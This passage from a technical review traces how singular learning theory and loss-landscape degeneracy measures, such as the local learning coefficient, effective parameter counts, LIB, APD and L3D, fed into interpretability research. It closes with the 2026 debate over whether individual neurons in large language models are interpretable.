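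It is tempting to read a low λ as a sign that a network uses few parameters, which would fit the 2022 idea that broad basins come from discarded information or redundant features. Murfet (2024), in *Simple versus Short*, showed that error correction can lower λ too. The argument uses a computer program with a small probability ε of misreading one symbol of its own code. If a single misreading makes the output wrong, the squared error is proportional to ε², and λ for that symbol is 1/2. Now suppose the program reads the symbol three times and takes a majority vote. The output is wrong only if at least two readings fail, which has a probability of about 3ε². The squared error is then proportional to ε⁴ and λ falls to 1/4, although the program still needs the symbol and may have become longer. (Murfet's general bound for a symbol that tolerates s misreadings is 1/(s + 2), or 1/3 here.)

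So a broad basin can surround a computation that does extra work to correct errors. Murfet suggested looking for error correction in "backup heads", parts of a language model that take over when another part fails, but did not know whether neural network training favors error correction.

### How the theory reached alignment research

Watanabe had neural networks in mind from the start, when the best ones were small. For years the theory had few followers outside Watanabe's students and collaborators. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Filan interviewed Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, about what changed. Murfet, who was interested in deep learning, had found the subject through Watanabe's book. When Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked what the theory could say about alignment, Murfet first answered that it wasn't useful. The pace of AI progress and further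 reading on alignment changed Murfet's mind.

In mid-2023 Murfet outlined a program modeled on developmental biology. The idea was that if learning proceeds through phase transitions, researchers might understand a network's structure by watching it form. Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and some of Murfet's students developed this into developmental interpretability, the study of how structure arises in a network during training. John Wentworth, who had mentored the August 2022 team, also wrote about links between SLT and alignment, but Murfet came to the theory through Watanabe's work rather than the basin posts.

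The comments on *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* connect the two lines of thought. The post splits the Hessian into the same two terms as the August derivation and considers which part could reveal anything about generalization. In the main term, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs mostly measure how far the outputs are from the correct answers. The rest of that term is the Jacobian, which also determines the neural tangent kernel, already a standard tool for modeling generalization, so the post argues that one might as well study the Jacobian directly. It acknowledges giving little attention to the other term, which contains the second derivatives of the outputs.

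Researchers also had a practical reason to lose interest in such measures. Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many quantities computed on trained networks to explain generalization are fragile. For example, changing the learning rate can reverse the trend in one of them while barely affecting the network's performance.

A reply to the retrospective argued that SLT answers its doubts. It held that the broad-basin intuition is roughly right but "needs to be heavily caveated", because pictures of valleys in two or three dimensions are misleading about the geometry of a real network. A good example is in the retrospective itself, which mentions f(x) = abx at a = b = 0, where the Jacobian is zero, as an extreme and probably rare exception. If the correct output is 0, this is the crossing worked out above, where SLT gives a definite coefficient but a method based only on the Jacobian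 finds nothing. The reply left a harder crossing, w₁⁴w₂⁶, as an exercise; its λ is 1/6, the smaller of 1/4 and 1/6.

The reply also claimed that λ dominates Bayesian learning from about 200 examples onward, which is too strong as a general rule. The formula for F holds as n grows without limit, and its smaller terms include the probability the learner gave the region before seeing any data. Murfet told Filan that this term was not negligible at the sample sizes Murfet's group used in experiments on a small model.

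### Watching the coefficient during training

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a language model, so researchers estimate it by sampling. A random walk starts at the trained parameters. Its steps combine random noise with a downhill push from the loss and a pull back toward the start. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the walk − loss at the start),

where nβ sets how strongly the walk favors low loss. For the loss w^(2k), with a weak pull, the average is 1/(2k × nβ), so the estimate comes out at 1/(2k), as it should. The usual form of this walk is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which computes each downhill push from a few examples.

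Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One, with about 3 million parameters, learned to predict text. They divided its training into five stages at the points where the LLC curve leveled off, then looked for changes in the network's behavior and structure that matched those stages.

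In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token (a word or piece of a word) tends to follow the current one. From then until step 6,500, it learned common longer phrases and began to use the positions of tokens. It then built an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The circuit is made of attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Heads that look back at the previous token formed between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and the heads that complete the circuit formed by step 17,000. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage.

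The other transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Over the first 1,000 steps it learned to predict zero, the best guess that ignores the examples. By step 40,000 it could use them. In the next two stages, up to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in its final normalization layer went to zero, and the estimated LLC fell sharply. Hoogland and colleagues conjectured that the outputs had become insensitive to many parameters, which would explain part of the fall. They again found nothing notable in the fifth stage.

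Eight of the ten stages matched a recognizable change, and repeated training runs gave similar divisions. In the second model, statistics based on the Hessian did not show the boundaries clearly. These results are decent evidence that the LLC registers some large changes in computation, including some that barely show in the loss curve. A prediction would have been stronger evidence, since the researchers looked for matching changes after they had the boundaries. They did not claim that changes in degeneracy cause the other changes. The LLC also does not identify what has changed. Theory does not fully explain why it falls during some stages, including the third stage of the language model, because the standard examples of phase transitions involve an increase in λ.

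### How far to trust the estimates

Murfet had been very pessimistic about estimating λ in large models. The best check so far uses deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi derived the true values. Estimates were fairly accurate for these networks up to 100 million parameters. Murfet told Filan that there was "basically no idea" whether the values for language models were right, and that most likely they were not. Murfet trusted changes in the estimate more than its absolute size.

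Even changes in the estimated LLC during training need careful interpretation. The LLC is defined only at a minimum, but a network in the middle of training is usually still on a slope. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows that on a perfectly straight slope the usual estimate is negative, which is impossible for a true LLC, because the walk moves to lower loss than it had at the start. An alternative estimator uses the variance of the loss along the walk and so needs no baseline, but evaluating the loss on small batches of data adds noise. In five networks trained on MNIST, this noise made up an estimated 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40 (after 40 passes through the data). The raw measure fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five networks. After correction for the noise, every network instead showed a dip in mid-training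 followed by a rise, so an uncorrected curve could give the wrong picture of how a network develops.

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues made the first comparison between such geometry and an independently identified mechanism in a pretrained language model. They studied how Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters and 154 saved training checkpoints, closes nested brackets correctly. They identified a circuit for this task by disabling parts of the model and observing the effect. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, the blocks of ordinary neurons). They then measured how the predictions responded to small changes in each component's weights.

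At the end of training, the estimated LLC ranked all 144 components in roughly the same order as the damage from disabling them, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text the correlation was only 0.16, although Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on such text. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its causal effect. But matching each component's curvature with the median effect across the whole model gave 0.50, so most of the agreement came from a trend all components shared. Geometric measures of this kind are therefore better at showing when the model is changing than which part is responsible.

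Adding up measurements of single components also missed the redundancy among the eight attention heads in the first layer. These heads back one another up, so disabling them together does far more damage than the sum of disabling each alone. Changes in their summed curvature had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the summed effects of disabling each head, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of disabling all eight together.

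The most awkward result for SLT is that, in one model and task, the distinction between w² and w⁴ that motivated the LLC made almost no difference locally. Under standard settings, the SGLD walk moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the same computation. A pull strong enough to prevent this produced an estimate that reflected only the pull. When Ji and colleagues confined their samples to the region where predictions stayed nearly the same, the fourth-order correction was typically 0.032% of the estimate at one representative setting. The rest came from counting directions whose curvature exceeded a cutoff, and lowering the cutoff kept adding directions, with no natural place to stop. The estimate therefore depended on a chosen scale, much as Hebbar's volume depended on an added constant.

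Another option is to measure volume at a fixed threshold instead of estimating the exponent. In 2025, Scherlis and Belrose measured what they called local volume, the amount of parameter space around a trained network in which its behavior stays similar. The basic method measures how far the network can move in random directions before its behavior changes too much. With N parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of that distance raised to the power N, so a few rare directions with long distances can dominate the average. In the earlier ellipse with radii of 0.1 and 2, half of all directions give an area estimate less than a tenth of the true area. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this underestimate by using gradient information from the optimizer to favor directions in which the network can probably move farther. They found that local volume shrinks as a language model trains, and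 that networks that overfit their data occupy smaller volumes than networks that generalize well. This supports a link between volume and the complexity of the learned behavior, but a single volume cannot show which features or circuits produce that behavior.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

SLT describes how a posterior changes as the number of examples grows, whereas ordinary training follows a single path through parameter space, often on a fixed dataset. Murfet said in the interview with Filan that treating training steps as additional examples had no rigorous justification. In the small model Murfet's group studied, SGD tended to make the transitions that the Bayesian theory favors, but the general relation between SGD and the theory was unknown. Murfet expected this gap to matter less if the coefficient kept matching independently observed structure, because the coefficient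 measures how the loss responds to changed weights whether or not training is Bayesian.

Grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and much later begins to generalize, shows why the gap matters. Cullen and colleagues explain it as a move from a memorizing basin to a generalizing basin with a lower LLC. In their experiments on modular addition, the estimated LLC tracked the onset of generalization. Because the dataset is fixed, however, the theory ranks the two basins without predicting when SGD will move between them. They leave that timing to the dynamics of training. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a deeper doubt by citing an analysis of the same task with squared-error loss. The analysis made exact predictions that matched experiments, and in it no single basin determines the free energy, even for a Bayesian learner.

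## Searching for a network's features in its loss landscape (2024 to 2026)

Lucius Bushnaq continued the August 2022 project at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, now with tools from singular learning theory. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argued that many of a network's parameters play no part in its computation and obscure the parts that do. A description of the network that left out these parameters should be easier to understand.

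### Counting the parameters that matter

The LLC of the training loss is not quite the right count for this purpose, because two networks can have the same loss and compute different functions. For instance, one might have errors of 0.1 and 0 on two examples while the other has errors of 0 and 0.1. The LLC also requires the network to be at a minimum of the loss, which training often does not reach.

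Bushnaq and colleagues therefore replaced the training loss with a behavioral loss, which compares a changed network with the original instead of with the correct answers:

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σₓ ‖f(x, θ) − f(x, θ*)‖².

Here θ* is the original parameter setting and n is the number of training inputs. The behavioral loss is zero at θ*, so every network is at a minimum of its own behavioral loss, however badly it fits the data. At any other parameter setting, the loss is zero only if the network's outputs match those at θ* on every training input.

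This also avoids an assumption in the August 2022 derivation, which needed a perfect fit to drop the term containing the network's errors. In the behavioral loss, the corresponding differences are zero at θ* by construction, so the Hessian's entries are exactly inner products between output derivatives. But the behavioral loss shows only how a network can change without changing its outputs, not which solutions training is more likely to reach.

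The LLC also describes the limit in which the loss threshold ε shrinks to zero, so it counts only exact degeneracy. Two networks that differ by a little noise would count as different, even if they run the same algorithm. Bushnaq and colleagues instead measured the exponent at a chosen threshold:

λ(ε) = ε × d log V(ε)/dε,

where V(ε) is the volume with behavioral loss below ε. They called 2λ(ε) the effective parameter count.

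Bushnaq and colleagues gave the example of the one-parameter loss c²w² + w⁴ with a small c. Both terms equal c⁴ at w = c, so the behavior changes around a threshold of ε = c⁴. (The paper mistakenly prints c^(1/4).) With c = 0.1, the crossover is near 0.0001. The effective parameter count is 0.52 at a threshold of 0.01, where the quartic term dominates, 0.72 at 0.0001 and 0.99 at 0.000001. The parameter therefore counts as about half a parameter or a whole one, depending on the threshold. They left the choice of threshold open, but suggested that a researcher comparing several training runs might use the typical difference between them.

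### Where the free parameters come from

The derivative of an output with respect to a weight is the weight's input activation times the output's sensitivity to the sum that the weight feeds into. A layer has free parameters if either the activations or the sensitivities, which the paper calls Jacobians, are linearly dependent over the training data.

Suppose one activation always equals the sum of two others, a₃ = a₁ + a₂. A neuron in the next layer can increase its weights on a₁ and a₂ by any amount and reduce its weight on a₃ by the same amount without changing its input. Every neuron in the next layer has this freedom. If 100 activations span only 90 dimensions and feed 50 neurons, there are 10 independent dependencies, so the 5,000 weights can change in 10 × 50 = 500 independent directions without affecting the neurons' inputs. In real networks such dependencies are only approximate,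 so directions in which the activations are smaller than about √ε count as missing.

Dependent Jacobians also produce directions with zero curvature. If the output's sensitivities to the 50 neurons span only 45 dimensions, there are another 5 × 100 = 500 such directions. Fifty of these are already among the 500 from the activations, so the total is 950. The loss may not be completely flat along the directions from dependent Jacobians, however, because higher-order terms can still raise it, as in the earlier example θ³.

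ReLU neurons can add further freedom if they are synchronized, meaning they are active on exactly the same training inputs. Synchronized neurons behave like a linear layer with a single on-off switch, so one can replace each of them with a positive mixture of the group and undo the mixing in the next layer's weights. Four synchronized neurons allow 16 independent changes, one for each entry in a 4 × 4 mixing matrix, as long as the sums entering them are linearly independent. Without synchronization, they would allow only the four rescalings described earlier, one for each neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues did not expect these three sources to explain all the degeneracy in real networks.

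Bushnaq and colleagues also returned to the original aim of measuring modularity. Free directions in two disconnected modules cannot interfere with each other. If the modules are connected, moving along one free direction may remove another. With the loss w₁²w₂², for example, one weight can vary without raising the loss from zero only while the other weight is zero. All else being equal, a modular network should therefore be more degenerate. They could not establish this for networks in general, because their argument held the connections between the modules fixed.

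Still, the argument suggested a way to weigh those connections by how much freedom each removes. That amount depends on the logarithm of the connection's weight and falls to zero at a weight of √ε. If the threshold ε is 0.0001, for example, one connection with weight 1 removes as much freedom as two independent connections with weight 0.1, and a connection with weight 0.01 removes none.

### The Local Interaction Basis

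*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) turned the analysis of activations and Jacobians into a practical method, abbreviated LIB. Like the layer-by-layer proposal of August 2022, LIB starts with the principal components of each layer's activations. It discards the directions with almost no variation and rescales the others to equal variance.

They then work backward from the output. For each layer, they use derivatives to measure how strongly every direction affects each feature in the next layer on every input. A singular value decomposition of these derivatives gives a new set of perpendicular directions, ordered by influence. They drop the directions with almost no influence and scale the rest in proportion to their influence. Finally, they estimate how much each feature contributes to each feature in the next layer, draw the contributions as a graph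 and search it for modules.

With the variances equalized, rescaling a neuron no longer changes which features the method finds, as it could in the 2022 proposal.

The first test used five small transformers that had learned to add numbers modulo 113. In the middle of the three layers examined, principal component analysis gave a total of around 14 features across the five networks that seemed irrelevant to the output, while LIB gave 3. This improvement is expected because principal component analysis keeps any direction with a lot of variation, whether or not the network uses it.

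But LIB features were generally no more likely than principal components to have a single meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues counted how many of the leading features followed one wave almost entirely, and LIB had more of these in only one of the five networks. LIB needed fewer interactions than principal components across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP layer in only three.

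The results were better on CIFAR-10, where the test networks had two hidden layers of 60 neurons. In each layer, LIB isolated the distinction between animals and vehicles in one direction, while principal components spread it over several. The direction in the final layer had an AUROC (the probability of ranking a random animal and a random vehicle in the right order) of 0.932, against 0.946 for the whole network. When the researchers set the direction to its average value for the correct category, animal or vehicle, the network's accuracy across all ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good evidence that the network uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles.

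LIB mostly failed on GPT2-small, a language model with 12 layers. The first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but a random selection of the others had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but this pattern did not explain its weaker responses. Principal components were about as interpretable as LIB's directions, and the interaction graph showed no useful modules. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that LIB in its current form was not applicable to large language models.

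### More features than dimensions

They thought the most likely cause was that LIB cannot find more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. A network can exceed this limit through superposition, representing features as directions that are not orthogonal. This works if only a few features are active at a time, so that they seldom interfere.

The standard toy example stores five features in two dimensions, with directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If the directions have length 1 and one feature is active, reading along its own direction gives 1, along the two neighboring directions 0.31, and along the other two −0.81. A ReLU with a suitable threshold can turn all four unwanted readings into zero.

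No orthogonal basis can separate these five features, because a plane has at most two mutually orthogonal directions. If the features are independent and equally common, the activations vary equally in every direction, so principal component analysis cannot single out one perpendicular pair. The August 2022 method would therefore fail here even with unlimited data. The formula for the Hessian still holds under superposition, but its orthogonal combinations cannot be assumed to match the concepts a layer represents.

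### From activations to parameters

The same toy network's weight matrix has two rows and five columns, and each column contains the two weights that belong to one feature. The matrix is the sum of five matrices, each with one of the columns and zeros everywhere else. These five matrices are orthogonal as vectors in parameter space because no two have a nonzero entry in the same place, although the directions they produce in the two-dimensional layer overlap.

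*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) to find such parts automatically. APD trains a set of candidate components, each of which assigns a value to every weight in the network, so that their sum matches the original weights. For each batch of inputs, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the output. It then runs the network using only the sum of the most important components as weights, and trains those components to reproduce the original output. A further penalty favors components of low rank, which read from and write to few directions.

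The idea extends the basin argument from a whole dataset to single inputs. If a network does not use a component for a given input, its parameters can vary along that component without changing the output for that input. The component is then a free direction for that input, even though it matters for others.

On the pentagon network, the components pointed in almost the same directions as the true columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 is a perfect match), but were about 11% too short. A singular value decomposition of the same matrix can give at most two components.

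In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons had to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input. APD found a component for each function, even though the functions shared neurons. APD also worked when the 50 neurons were divided between two layers, but more of the components mixed two functions. Braun and colleagues described training on the pentagon network as very brittle and had not yet scaled the method beyond toy models.

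*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) decomposes gradients instead of the weights themselves. Its method, L3D, measures the difference between the network's output on one input and a reference, which is its output on another randomly chosen input. It then computes the gradient of this difference with respect to the parameters, holding the reference fixed. For a network with one output and squared error, this gradient is proportional to Hebbar's behavioral gradient. L3D learns a set of low-rank parameter directions such that the gradient for any pair of inputs can be approximated with only a few of them.

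L3D recovered all five features of a pentagon network of the same kind, with a reconstruction error of 19% that Chrisman and colleagues attributed to interference between features. Moving the parameters along one of the learned directions mainly changed the output for the matching feature. The team also reported preliminary results on a real transformer and an image model.

Both methods can recover more features than a layer has dimensions, which LIB could not do. Most of the evidence comes from networks whose correct decomposition the researchers knew in advance. Researchers have no such answer to check against in a large language model, so they would have to judge a decomposition by how well it predicts the effects of changing the model.

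### How many directions a network needs

In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) used the behavioral loss to ask how much of a trained network is redundant. They ranked the eigenvectors of that loss's Hessian by curvature. Starting from a reference point, such as the parameters before training, they restored only the part of the learned change along the first k eigenvectors. The smallest k that recovered a given level of performance was the network's behavioral recovery rank.

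In the main experiment, a student network learned to imitate a teacher with 10 hidden neurons. While the student was narrower than the teacher, the number of important directions grew by about 10.8 for each neuron added. Once the student was as wide as the teacher, this fell to 1.7, although each neuron still added 21 parameters. So for a task of fixed, known difficulty, the number of important directions mostly stops growing once the network is large enough. This is some of the clearest support for the 2022 idea that the shape of a basin depends on what the network computes.

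The result did not carry over to MNIST. The researchers trained networks with 26,506 to 152,970 parameters, and the recovery rank rose roughly in proportion to size. They interpret this as a sign that wider networks gain further relevant directions. But test accuracy stayed between 95.3% and 97.1%, so the rank did not simply measure task performance. They trained only one network of each width, and function-preserving rescaling can change the leading eigenvectors.

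Matveev and colleagues also compared the recovery rank with pruning, which removes weights or neurons from a trained network. They tried three pruning methods without retraining. In the student networks, the number of parameters that pruning had to keep continued to grow after the recovery rank leveled off. Each eigenvector can combine weights from all the neurons, so much of the redundancy probably lies in combinations of weights that pruning cannot remove one weight or neuron at a time. Using the eigenvectors instead of pruning would be impractical, since storing just one takes as many numbers as storing the whole network.

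### Whether neurons are the wrong unit

The 2022 proposal and its successors assumed that single neurons are poor units for understanding a network, because many respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on the cutoff for counting weak activations and on what qualifies as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

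On this account, most neurons that look polysemantic came to detect new things by association. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained an early image model, InceptionV1, with ordinary improvements to its architecture. Almost no neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the improved version.

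The essay drew both enthusiasm and doubt. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its expert blocks, the parts it uses selectively, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

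This sparsity may be less helpful in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. So even if each neuron is understandable, a complete explanation of one prediction gets longer as models grow.

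Shone and Dunlap (2026), in the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judged neurons by what they contribute to the output as well as by what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Considering a neuron's effect on the output resembles the reasoning behind LIB, which also considers how a direction affects later layers.

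These findings weaken the case for replacing neurons with orthogonal combinations of them. Neurons are also mathematically special because a ReLU acts on each one separately. Mixing them therefore gives an equivalent network of the same form only in special cases, such as when the neurons are synchronized. LIB still treats all directions in a layer alike.

A neuron can have a clear role without being indispensable, so the results on pruning are compatible with neurons being understandable. Shone and Dunlap found that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.
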